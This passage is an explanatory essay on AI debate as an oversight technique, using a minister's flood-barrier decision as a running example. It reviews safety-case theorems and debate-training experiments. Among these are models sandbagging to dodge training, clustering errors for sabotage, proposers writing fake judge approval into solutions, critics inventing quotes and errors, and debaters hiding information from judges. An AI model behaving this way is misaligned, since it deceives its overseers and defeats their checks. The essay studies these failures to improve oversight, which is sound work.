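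Bob could use the same trick against an honest Alice, by casting a little doubt on each of ten true subclaims and so denying the conclusion. The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments, in which small doubts about the parts cannot produce a large doubt about the whole. An argument has stability factor *s* if, whenever the chance of each subclaim being wrong is at most *e*, the chance of the conclusion changing is at most *s* × *e*. In the earlier example of a claim that two thirds of studies support, *s* is 4. If a claim needs all ten of its subclaims, *s* is 10, because a 10 per cent doubt about each subclaim can overturn the claim completely.

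When Alice has only an unstable argument, the protocol rejects it even if it is true. This is safe but unhelpful, and it could exclude many engineering arguments, since a barrier may work only if its gates, pumps and power supply all work.

The resulting theorem gives a version of the error bound in the safety case. If Alice can nearly always find a stable argument whose parts she can solve, then at every approximate equilibrium she answers correctly more than 1 − 5*ε* of the time. With *ε* at 0.01, that is more than 95 per cent. (This *ε* is a setting in the theorem, not the error limit in the safety case.)

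But the conditions are strict. For an argument with *s* = 4 and three levels of subclaims, the debaters have to be within about 0.00004 of their best achievable payoffs, on a scale from −1 to 1, and each condition on Alice's arguments may fail on at most one question in 25,600. The computation Bob is allowed in the proof also includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims at each level. With ten subclaims the factor is about a billion, so *q* has to be small. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the paper's authors found the error and corrected it for the July 2026 version.

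The 95 per cent is an average over questions, so all the errors could fall on one kind of question. The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* rewards honesty on every question, but Bob may need many attempts to expose a lie. With *s* = 4 and three levels, one debate is guaranteed only a 1 in 64 (1/4³) chance of catching a wrong answer. Raising that chance to 99 per cent could take about 290 debates. The paper also proves that no protocol can do much better unless it uses more information about human judgement than people's answers to individual questions. Those odds can still discourage lying over thousands of training debates, but a minister who stages one debate under these rules might have little chance of exposing a lie.

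### Whether training reaches the equilibrium

These theorems describe equilibria, so a company also has to show that its training got close to one. Buhl and colleagues would look for diminishing returns from further training as a sign of this, but returns could also diminish because the debaters are stuck in habits that no small change improves. The evidence that ordinary training would find the right equilibrium is weak because it comes from games small enough to write out in a table.

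Training also cannot reward a strategy that debaters never try. The safety case therefore needs evidence that debaters are not holding back strong arguments, perhaps deliberately to prevent training from reinforcing them. Buhl and colleagues do not yet know how to get this evidence.

One attempt to train a prover and an estimator produced discouraging results. In *When Debate Fails*, a paper for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Guan and Hou (2026) used two copies of a small, 1-billion-parameter Llama model to debate multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. Stronger commercial models judged the final subclaims by majority vote over several checks. After each round of debates, the estimator trained to make its probabilities match those judgements. The prover trained by reinforcement learning after every fifth round.

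Over as many as 100 rounds, the estimator's accuracy stayed near 60 per cent with no clear upward trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did little better. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave almost all of them probabilities near one half.

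Guan and Hou describe this as collapse into uninformative equilibria, and argue that incentives that are good in theory may not be learnable by the usual methods. Their measurements fit a simpler explanation at least as well. The prover received only about 20 updates in 100 rounds and barely changed, so it may never have reached any equilibrium. If the prover cannot write relevant subclaims, the judgements at the end give it very little information about how to improve.

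The study does not show how larger models would behave. The debates were shallow, and Guan and Hou did not measure obfuscation, the problem the protocol was designed to address. Training the 8-billion-parameter version for 120 rounds took four days. Guan and Hou say their results do not refute prover-estimator debate, and they recommend making the judgements reliable and training the estimator separately before the two models compete. Their experiment does show that a company cannot assume it has reached the equilibrium just because it used the right rewards.

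### Continued training and low stakes

Even if training succeeds, the agent will still meet new kinds of questions when people use it, and it might have behaved well in training only to avoid being changed. Buhl and colleagues deal with both problems through online training. A debate assesses every answer and action, and every *k* steps the company updates the agent using the same reward as before. If the agent starts to behave worse, it loses debates, and the next updates push it back towards its earlier behaviour.

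This takes time, so the safety case works only when stakes are low, meaning that a small number of bad decisions can do only a small amount of damage. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can cost, *k* the number of decisions before retraining, and *T* the total number of decisions. With a perfect training objective, the total loss compared with an aligned system would grow no faster than

ρ*k*√*T*.

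Such a limit on the total loss from learning on the job is called a regret bound. The loss per decision is at most about ρ*k*/√*T*, which shrinks as the decisions accumulate. But debate training is not perfect, and still leaves errors in a fraction ε′ of cases. Buhl and colleagues add a term for these, which gives

ρ*k*√*T* + ρε′*T*.

The second term grows in direct proportion to the number of decisions, so the loss it adds per decision never falls. The table shows what happens if one decision can cause a loss of at most 1 unit, retraining happens every 10 decisions, and 1 per cent of answers remain wrong. It leaves out a constant factor that the formula does not specify.

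| Decisions | Loss while learning | Loss from remaining errors | Total per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.01 | 10.01 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 1.01 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.11 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.02 |
| 100,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.011 |

For a hundred decisions or fewer, the bound is useless, because the loss from any one decision can't exceed 1 unit anyway. It becomes informative only over thousands of decisions. Mathematicians have proved bounds of this kind for simpler learning problems than training a neural network, so the formula may not hold for real AI systems.

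Low average losses would not rule out serious sabotage if the agent could save its errors for a single attempt. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that every error is as harmful as possible, and ask how many errors the agent would need for sabotage. Suppose the agent takes 2,000 actions in a run, one in a thousand is bad, and sabotaging a paper takes 20 bad actions. The agent would make two bad actions per run on average. If its errors were independent, 20 in one run would be practically impossible. But if they could cluster, the same average would allow 20 in one run out of ten and none in the other nine.

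The company has some protection against clustering. It resets the datacentre after each run, so errors cannot build up from one run to the next. It also trains a separate version of the model to check the finished paper and accepts the paper only if it passes several debates in a row. These precautions depend on the company controlling everything that leaves the datacentre.

Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong safety case of this kind. Theorists have since proved more about the debate protocols, but evidence about exploration, human input and training is still missing. The July 2026 version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* acknowledges that the wider safety case has "a lot more holes to fill."

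### One barrier and a frozen advisor

Suppose researchers filled all those gaps, and the minister's advisor finished debate training with a proven error rate of 1 per cent on its training questions. Suppose its maker then froze its weights and sold access to governments. The advisor should still be right about 99 per cent of the time on questions much like those it trained on, which is a good reason to consult it. But the safety case would not cover its advice on the barrier.

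The advisor is no longer being trained, so nothing corrects it if it does worse on questions about rivers and storm tides than on those it trained on. Restarting the training would not help with this decision, because the minister would approve or refuse the barrier before the next update, and it might be decades before a storm showed whether the choice was right.

The stakes are also high and the decision is rare, so the first row of the table applies. For a single decision, the bound on the loss is ten times the worst possible loss, which is no use to the minister. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that most learning algorithms with formal regret guarantees assume every mistake is recoverable and rely on trying more or less everything. They suggest multiplying the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each decision instead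 of adding up losses. A government that took 100 such decisions, each with an independent 99 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, would have only about a 37 per cent chance of avoiding it every time. Their learner can ask a mentor for help a limited number of times, which is closer to what a cautious ministry would do.

The safety case also doesn't cover part of the barrier question. Buhl and colleagues restrict it to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and exclude value judgements. Whether the pumps can keep up with the river is at least an empirical question, though not one about AI research. How much extra flooding the suburbs should accept to protect the city centre is a value judgement, and an advisor with a perfect record on pumps has no special authority to settle it.

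The sketch includes a system that resembles the minister's advisor. Besides the isolated agent, the company has a second copy of the model that discusses research plans with staff but cannot run code, so it can affect the world only through what it persuades people to do. Buhl and colleagues leave this copy out of their main argument because it would need a separate argument covering manipulation, misleading advice and overreliance. Those are also the main risks for a minister, and a ministry is usually less able than an AI company to record and study what its advisors tell people.

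Advice can also mislead without containing any errors. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) analyse a debater that wants to win and also to convey information to the judge about an unrelated matter. It can shade its statements by amounts too small to lose the debate, and the information it conveys can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Their result is mathematical, and they did not observe real models doing this. But an advisor could be right about the barrier and still illustrate every point with successful projects by the same construction firm, and a verdict on the barrier would not penalize the advisor for doing so. Holland, Zhu and Xue propose checking for small deviations that persist over many rounds, which would take the judge more work.

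Researchers have suggested ways to extend the guarantee to decisions like this one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the opponent after training and trust an answer only if the opponent does not point out a flaw. Buhl and colleagues suggest generating many candidate actions and using debate to assess them before anyone acts on one. In the minister's case, the advisor would produce several plans for the river mouth, and each would be debated before one was chosen. Buhl and colleagues think this could reduce the expected loss, but would not by itself make a high-stakes decision safe.

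## What debate training changed in experiments

Early experiments on debate training measured how often a judge picked the right side after reading the trained debaters' arguments. The experimenters told each debater which side to take, so the debaters gave no answers of their own, and the experiments could not measure how often a trained system's first answer was right.

Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes an experiment in which Ansh Radhakrishnan trained models from the company's Claude 2 generation to argue about short stories that they could read but the judge could not. The debaters became more convincing, but their greater skill did not clearly make the judge more accurate. The judge's accuracy rose from 73.1 to 77.7 per cent, but Radhakrishnan was also training the judge on the correct answers. Both figures average over the same set of debaters, so the gain came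 from the judge's training.

Arnesen and colleagues trained a small Llama model to debate the same kind of question while keeping the judge fixed, and the judge became 4 percentage points more accurate. When they trained a consultant to persuade the judge with no opponent, the judge did not improve. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as before, whereas the consultant repeated itself.

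Replying to the opponent added little to the judge's accuracy. Averaged over training, the judge was right 68 per cent of the time with one consultant, 75 per cent with two consultants' arguments side by side, neither written in reply to the other, and 77 per cent with a debate. Most of the benefit came from seeing both cases together, which a minister can do by asking two advisors for separate briefs.

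### Adding a critic to mathematics training

Kenton and colleagues measured the first answer instead. Their debaters began as a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model that had been trained on examples but not yet with reinforcement learning. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the problems resembled those in a difficult American school competition. Alone, the judge could solve about 67 per cent of the problems held back for testing. The debaters started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

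The team compared three ways of rewarding the proposer. Only one based the reward on the true answers, which the team otherwise used just to measure progress.

| What determined the proposer's reward | Highest accuracy on held-back problems | What further training did |
|---|---|---|
| The judge read the solution alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell although the reward kept rising |
| The judge also read a critic's attack | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its highest level |
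| A program checked the true answer | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

The critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. That is only 2 percentage points, based on three training runs without a critic and four with one. Kenton and colleagues think it matters more that accuracy did not fall afterwards. A company that trains a model on questions without known answers cannot see when accuracy peaks, so it doesn't know when to stop training.

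Accuracy lasted because the judge stayed reliable. The team measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares the judge's verdicts with the truth. Let *TP* and *FP* be the numbers of correct and incorrect solutions that the judge accepts, and *TN* and *FN* the numbers of incorrect and correct solutions that it rejects. The coefficient is

(*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)).

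The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have no connection with the truth. If a judge accepts 76 of 80 correct solutions and 19 of 20 incorrect ones, its verdicts are right 77 per cent of the time, but the coefficient is 0 because it accepts 95 per cent of both kinds. During training, the coefficient fell steadily without a critic but held up for much longer with one.

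Without a critic, the proposer learned to write the judge's opinion into its own solutions. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of solutions contained remarks in the voice of the judge or an imaginary critic. The judge's own explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

One of these solutions concerned a boss who puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile during the day. The secretary types whichever letter is on top, and has typed letter 8 by lunchtime. The task is to count the orders in which the remaining letters could be typed after lunch. The proposer assumed that letter 9 arrives next and is typed first, which leaves 2⁷ = 128 possibilities for the other seven. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after some of the others are finished. Each possible set of *k* letters remaining from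 the first seven therefore gives *k* + 2 orders instead of one, and the total is 704. The real judge accepted the solution, which included the words "Easy win" and imagined approval from the judge and the critic.

Critics limited to 100 words caught some errors of this kind. In one debate, the proposer found the minimum of an expression by setting a variable to a value it could not take. The critic pointed this out in a few sentences, and the judge ruled against the solution. Other critiques were quibbles over points such as whether the problem meant real or complex numbers, but these rarely won a majority of the judge's votes.

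Training also had to keep the contest between the critic and the proposer balanced. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every debate, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this, but a critic with 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will probably learn to fool the judge unless the developer restricts it.

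A harder test used a judge that could not reason privately and had to answer in fewer than fifty words. This judge was easier to fool, and the critic began inventing quotations from the solution. When the proposer could reply to the critic, accuracy returned almost to the level the normal judge had reached with a single critique. With the normal judge, an extra reply made no difference.

Having the judge choose the better of two solutions did not work as well as adding a critic, and the proposer learned to fool the judge even faster than in the runs without a critic. Two separate briefs did help the judge in the experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, where it needed quotations from a story it could not read. They may help less when the judge has all the facts and has to find an error in the reasoning.

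These runs also offer some evidence on whether training reaches an equilibrium. Kenton and colleagues made earlier and later versions of the proposer and critic play each other. After about 40 per cent of the training, later versions no longer did consistently better than earlier ones, and there was no clear sign of the cycling that worried Irving and colleagues. One would expect these results near an equilibrium, but also if both sides were stuck.

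A separate experiment suggests that the critic had some unused ability. It learned to say fairly well whether a solution was correct when the team rewarded it for doing so, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth, perhaps because the judge's votes were noisy or the judge rarely changed its mind. A critic that can recognize a mistake may therefore still fail to convince a weaker judge of it, and an expert advising a minister can have the same problem.

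### Debaters instructed to mislead

In the experiment closest to the minister's problem, Kenton and colleagues began by instructing a dishonest proposer to solve each question privately, then write a convincing solution with a subtle mistake and a wrong final answer. At first it mostly obeyed, though not always skilfully. Some solutions gave a final answer that their steps did not support, and one revealed the deception with the line "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer".

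Accuracy therefore started far below its usual level, but during training it recovered to roughly the same peak as in the runs with ordinary instructions. The instruction to mislead was still in the prompt, but the proposer had stopped following it, and its solutions looked the same as those of a proposer that had never received it. The team thinks this happened because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer.

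A staged debate has no equivalent of this recovery. If the company behind one of the minister's advisors has secretly instructed it to favour the barrier, the advisor will behave like the model at the start of the experiment, when it still followed its instructions. A single verdict from the minister will not change the advisor's behaviour.

A proposer with no critic also recovered, so the critic was not the main cause of the recovery. The judge's rewards were enough to teach the proposer to ignore the instruction. The critic mattered more afterward, when a proposer without one learned to fool the judge, which reduced accuracy and the judge's reliability. Both stayed higher with a critic, including when the judge was weakened.

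These experiments do not show that debate training removes every hidden aim. The aim came from an instruction in a prompt, which is a mild form of misalignment, and Kenton and colleagues left goals that a model acquires in training for later work. The normal judge could solve about two thirds of the problems unaided, so it could often tell a right answer from a wrong one. A judge who knows as little about the subject as the minister knows about hydrology might reward the wrong behaviour.

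The team also told both sides to mislead the weakened judge, which for the critic meant defending wrong solutions and attacking correct ones. The proposer still reached about its usual peak accuracy, but training did not stop the critic from inventing arithmetic errors that the judge believed, so only the proposer was worth consulting.

### Better answers and worse debates

This difference between the two roles was even clearer in a concurrent experiment that Kenton and colleagues compare with their own. Another team trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters on competition mathematics, using a much smaller Llama model as the judge. The proposer's accuracy rose to between the levels reached without a critic and with true answers, as the team had hoped.

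In a version with two turns for each side, however, the judge became much less accurate after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to use strong, emotional language to condemn every solution as incomplete or inadequate. Sometimes it agreed with the proposer in its first turn and then attacked in its last, when the proposer could no longer answer. A judge as capable as the debaters stayed accurate for longer, but gradually got worse too.

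A proposer can learn from a judge that is getting worse because reinforcement learning compares the rewards of different attempts. Even if the judge rejects most correct solutions, the proposer benefits from being correct as long as the judge rejects wrong solutions more often. The following invented numbers illustrate how much the two measures can differ.

| | Early in training | Late in training |
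|---|---|---|
| Proposer's answers that are correct | 60% | 80% |
| Correct answers that the judge accepts | 90% | 30% |
| Wrong answers that the judge accepts | 30% | 5% |
| Verdicts that are right | 82% | 43% |

Late in training, a correct answer is still 25 percentage points more likely to be accepted than a wrong one, so the proposer keeps improving. A minister who reads only the first answer is right 80 per cent of the time, up from 60, but one who follows the verdict would do worse than chance.

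If the critic becomes so persuasive that the judge rejects everything, the difference disappears and the proposer has nothing to learn from. This would explain why accuracy rose in the Qwen experiment but collapsed at Google DeepMind when critiques had no word limit. The Qwen critic could write up to 768 tokens (words or parts of words) per turn, several times what the Google DeepMind critic was allowed. The different lengths probably explain much of the difference in the judges' results.

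The experiments also differed in other ways. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of its problems, and that the other team had limited the length of the model's reasoning to leave room for improvement. The published Qwen curves come from a single random seed, and that team put more effort into the debate prompts than into those for the comparison without a critic. The rise in accuracy is therefore less certain than the critic's bad behaviour, which appeared with both judges and which the Google DeepMind team also saw.

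In their post about the work, Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues the case regardless of the truth. Developers can discard such a critic after training, but a minister stages a debate partly to read the critic's reply.

Instructions may not be enough to make such a critic fair. By default, Google DeepMind instructed the critic to be an honest broker and to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded anything. It then behaved just like a critic instructed to find the strongest evidence against the solution, because both received the same reward.

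If a critic objects to nearly everything, the fact that it objected tells a minister little about whether a recommendation is sound. Suppose that 75 per cent of an advisor's recommendations are sound, and that a critic objects to 95 per cent of the sound ones and 99 per cent of the unsound ones. After an objection, the chance that the recommendation is unsound rises only from 25 to about 26 per cent. If the critic objected to 10 per cent of sound recommendations and 90 per cent of unsound ones, an objection would raise the chance to 75 per cent. The minister can still learn from the first critic, but only by checking its claims.

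One model played both roles, so a ministry that bought a debate-trained advisor for its good first answers would also get a model that had learned to attack. It might return to attacking if the ministry asked it to review a rival's plan. Neither team tested this with an ordinary request for a review, so it is a risk to check for before relying on such an advisor as a critic.

People may also be harder to fool than the small models that served as judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that debates without any training made people more accurate but mostly did not help weaker AI judges. But nobody in the experiment faced a critic trained against human judges, and Carro and colleagues still list exploitation of judges as an unsolved problem for debate training.

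### Whether the critic needs training

Arcadia Alignment found that an ordinary critic worked as well as a trained one, at least when the models' weights stay fixed. This is useful because training a critic is expensive and can teach it bad habits. The researchers used best-of-N selection, which means sampling N responses and keeping the one the judge scores highest. This shifts responses in the direction that training would, at a fraction of the cost.

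In one experiment, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a set of 28 programming problems, formal proofs and visual puzzles, and used weaker models as judges.

1. The model writes 50 solutions, and then 50 critiques of each solution.
2. The judge reads every pair of solution and critique and estimates the probability that the solution is correct.
3. To imitate a trained critic, the researchers give more weight to the critiques that lower the judge's estimate most.
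4. To imitate a trained proposer, they give more weight to the solutions that keep the highest estimates after those critiques.
5. They calculate how often the favoured solutions are in fact correct.

The weights come from a simple formula. If someone draws *n* times at random from a pool of *N* solutions and keeps the best, the solution that ranks *r*-th from the bottom has a probability of

(*r*/*N*)*ⁿ* − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)*ⁿ*

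of being kept. With 50 solutions and 10 draws, the top one has about an 18 per cent chance, compared with 2 per cent for a random choice. The researchers can make either side's selection stronger by raising *n*, so they can test the proposer and the critic separately.

Without a critic, stronger selection made the programming solutions more convincing but less often correct. Adding an ordinary critic reversed this. Letting the proposer reply raised accuracy further on the programs and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs. Selecting the most damaging critiques added almost nothing beyond the ordinary critic's gains.

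Kenton and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion, that training the critic alongside the proposer was essential. In preliminary runs, they trained the proposer against fixed critics, and the results were no better than with no critic. They report this in one sentence without figures, so it is weaker evidence than their main result.

Different amounts of optimization could explain the disagreement. Best-of-N selection can only choose among things the model already writes, whereas reinforcement learning can gradually build up behaviour that was almost absent at the start. Arcadia Alignment's proposer never began to fool the judge despite the ordinary critic. If a better critic becomes useful only once that happens, the experiment stopped too early to show it. The researchers say their results do not settle whether optimizing the critic is useful, unnecessary or harmful.

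A related explanation seems to me even more likely to matter in practice. A proposer can reuse a trick from one problem on the next during a training run, but not under best-of-N selection.

When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of the problems, skill at mathematics carried over to new problems less well than skill at persuading the judge. Their explanation is that mathematical skills are specific to certain problems, while a judge's weaknesses may be the same across problems. A proposer that finds a phrase that persuades the judge can reuse it thousands of times, and a fixed critic cannot learn to expose it.

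The type of task also matters. On half of the ten programming problems, stronger selection helped the critic by finding inputs on which the program failed. On another problem, even the best critiques contained no working counterexample, and selecting among them did harm. An average over all the problems hides both effects. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies, in debates without training, this gap between what critics and judges can detect.

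One of Arcadia Alignment's successful critiques also shows that a critic can win with a bad argument. The program was supposed to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a branching network. For a centre with two neighbours, its formula gave 6. The critic said the correct figure was 4, and this false calculation made the judge certain that the program was wrong. The program was wrong, but the correct figure is 5. The first step from the centre reaches one neighbour. Each two-step trip back through the centre then has an even chance of ending at the other, so reaching it takes an average of two trips, or four more steps.

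Differences between the models explain less. Sonnet 4.6 is a finished product and may already be a good critic, but the fixed critics at Google DeepMind were also existing models. Practice as a critic may also make a model better at finding its own mistakes, and replacing the critic at Google DeepMind with a separate model would have removed that benefit too. Full training runs that differed only in whether the critic kept learning would help decide between these explanations.

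The disagreement matters less to the minister than to a developer. A critic needs to keep learning mainly because its proposer keeps learning, and neither learns during a staged debate. An ordinary critic may therefore be good enough to help choose among several plans for the river mouth, provided the advisors have not already learned elsewhere to fool judges.

In a follow-up analysis posted with Arcadia Alignment's results, simply averaging the judge's estimates over many ordinary critiques of the same solution helped a great deal. Picking out the harshest critique added little, except on programming problems when a reply was included. The minister could likewise ask for several independent critiques of each plan and give less weight to the one that sounds most alarming.

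### Training models to learn from each other's answers

Training can also change what models gain from a cooperative discussion. In the idealized calculation by Choi and colleagues, other models' answers count only as votes, and discussion brings no average gain. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for the model's own assessment of the reasoning it has read.

Suppose again that a model has a total weight *S* of belief, with a share *p* on the correct answer, and reads *n* answers from models like itself. It now also examines the arguments, and this adds a weight *m* of new belief, with a share *q* on the correct answer. Its new share on the correct answer is, on average,

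(*Sp* + *np* + *mq*) / (*S* + *n* + *m*) = *p* + *m*(*q* − *p*) / (*S* + *n* + *m*).

Discussion helps if the model is better at assessing arguments than at answering unaided (*q* > *p*), and does harm if it is worse (*q* < *p*). With *S* = 10, *n* = 4, *m* = 2, *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.8, one round raises the share from 50 to about 54 per cent.

Liu and colleagues tried to raise *q* by training. A model wrote several solutions to a mathematics problem. A program picked one with the most common answer and one with the second most common, and the model read both before answering again. Correct answers earned a reward in either round. For comparison, they trained the same models to solve problems alone. They then had five copies of each model answer a problem, read one another's solutions and answer again, and took a majority vote after each round of answers.

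| Model | Training | Vote before discussion | Vote after discussion | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Alone | 32.8% | 33.6% | +0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | With self-debate | 34.1% | 35.8% | +1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | Alone | 52.8% | 52.9% | +0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | With self-debate | 54.2% | 57.7% | +3.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Alone | 54.2% | 53.6% | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | With self-debate | 56.7% | 61.6% | +4.9 |

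The models that had only practised alone gained almost nothing from discussion, and the largest lost a little. After self-debate training, the same model gained almost 5 points from discussion. It also became better at answering alone, though some of that improvement may reflect extra practice, since self-debate gave each model more responses to learn from. On most of the tests, the benefit of discussion peaked after a few rounds and then declined as the copies' answers became more alike.

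This training was cooperative and its reward was based on known answers, so it didn't test whether competition makes a system honest. But it shows that a model can be good at answering questions and still gain nothing from hearing another model's reasons. If the minister asks the two advisors to confer about the barrier, how much they learn from each other will depend partly on whether their makers trained them to.

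## What advisors trained by other methods bring to a debate

Most AI systems a minister could consult today were trained by methods other than debate. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the method currently used depends on whether a computer can check the work. If a program can run the model's code or compare its answer with a known solution, the result determines the reward. For work that is harder to check, such as designing an experiment, companies rely largely on ratings from human experts or other AI models. Human ratings are expensive, and companies usually collect them in advance, so they may not fit the model's later behaviour. AI ratings are cheaper, but a model can learn to exploit the rater's mistakes.

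Advice on the barrier draws on both kinds of training, because a program can check whether an advisor added up the pump capacities correctly, but it takes a rater to say whether the advisor's recommendation seems sensible.

Companies also publish rules for their models and train the models to follow them. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its rules, called the Model Spec, around five values. It explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover. One of the values is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Another is human agency, which includes helping people to understand and choose for themselves. Anthropic's similar document, *Claude's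 Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), says that it plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour. Anthropic lists honesty among its aims for all current Claude models.

### Honesty without debate

An advisor that never went through debate training may still have had a lot of training in honesty. It may even be a fairer critic than a debate-trained one because, unlike the debaters in Google DeepMind's experiment, it was never rewarded for attacking correct answers.

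Ordinary training is weakest on questions that raters cannot check. Suppose an advisor overstates what the pumps can do, and a rater who is not an engineer approves the answer because it sounds careful. Training then rewards an overstatement that the rules forbid, and no opponent points it out. A company can hire engineers as raters, but that does not help with questions that even experts cannot check unaided.

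Published rules also describe what a company wants, which may differ from what its models do. *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that when OpenAI updated the Model Spec, it acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new version. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so the update alone may not change much about how OpenAI's models argue.

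### Arguing an assigned side

If both advisors recommend refusing the barrier, the minister can hear the case for it only by telling one of them to argue it. In the 2018 game, by contrast, debaters choose their own positions.

Training in honesty gives limited protection here, because the rules allow this kind of speech. Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, gives playing devil's advocate as an example of what Anthropic calls "performative assertions", and treats them as an exception to the usual rules of honesty. An advisor can therefore follow its rules while arguing for a barrier it would reject if the minister asked for its opinion.

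Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested whether a model's own opinion affects how well it argues. They put 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions to four models: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model answered every question five times, then answered a reworded version. They kept the 145 questions on which all four models were consistent, and treated those answers as the models' opinions. The models then debated each other, arguing both sides of each question, with a less capable model as judge.

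All four models were more persuasive when they defended their own opinions. This is encouraging for the minister, because it suggests that an advisor's real assessment can affect the outcome even when someone else assigns the sides. But a version of GPT-5 tended to prefer the arguments that contradicted a model's opinion. It compared arguments that the same model had written for opposite positions, without knowing which position the model held, and rated the ones that contradicted the model's opinion clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also cited more evidence and attacked the opponent more.

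Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes effort and may produce more elaborate arguments, although they are unsure whether this applies to AI. The judge's opinions could also explain both results. On any one question, the judge chose the same position in about 85 per cent of debates, whoever was arguing. If the debaters mostly shared the judge's opinions, a model defending its own view would usually be defending the judge's view too, and could win with weaker arguments. In that case, we could learn little from the experiment about how a minister with different views would judge a debate. The questions also had no correct answers, so the experiment could not test whether the judge was right.

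An advisor may also defend its assigned side half-heartedly. In their later experiment with human judges, Carro and colleagues required each debater to keep to one consistent line of argument, because they were concerned that models trained to be truthful would otherwise drift towards a shared position and express it in different words. If this happened in the barrier debate, the minister would hear a weak case for the barrier and could not tell whether the barrier was hard to defend or the advisor had stopped defending it.

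*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* avoids forced advocacy by letting the critic decide whether to agree with the proposer's answer. A minister can give a critic the same choice, but if the critic agrees, the minister has two matching recommendations and no argument to read, and has to decide how much weight to give their agreement.

### Mistakes that both advisors make

Agreement between advisors is strong evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models,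 even when different companies had made them. A minister who picks the best model from each of two companies is therefore likely to get two advisors that make similar mistakes.

The same problem appears in newer models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested how well models from three companies, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, could judge which of two responses was better. Each was right between 91 and 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

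These models were judging rather than advising, but the figures give an idea of what a minister might face. If each of two advisors is wrong on a fraction *q* of yes-or-no questions, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both are wrong is

*q*² + ρ*q*(1 − *q*).

The table shows the result when each advisor is right 92 per cent of the time.

| | Unrelated errors | Correlation of 0.56 |
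|---|---|---|
| Both advisors are right | 84.6% | 88.8% |
| The advisors disagree | 14.7% | 6.5% |
| Both advisors are wrong | 0.6% | 4.8% |

If the errors were unrelated, whenever one advisor was wrong, the other would be right 92 per cent of the time and could point out the mistake. With a correlation of 0.56, this falls to about 40 per cent. The rest of the time, both advisors give the minister the same wrong answer and have nothing to debate.

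Advisors built on different models often make the same mistakes, and copies of one model debating in self-play do so even more. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models of the same family and 0.47 between models of different families. Other things being equal, rival advisors are therefore better than copies at catching each other's mistakes. But self-play training rewards a critic for finding the proposer's mistakes, even those it would have made itself, and over thousands of debates it may learn how to find them. A minister can get some of this benefit by telling one advisor to attack the other's recommendation, which may lead it to check points it would otherwise have accepted.

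Organizations already consult several models at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) describes businesses that use hundreds of models from dozens of providers. Their software may choose one model for each question, take a vote or merge several answers. The European Parliament's platform also offers models from several companies, but that is not the same as having them debate.

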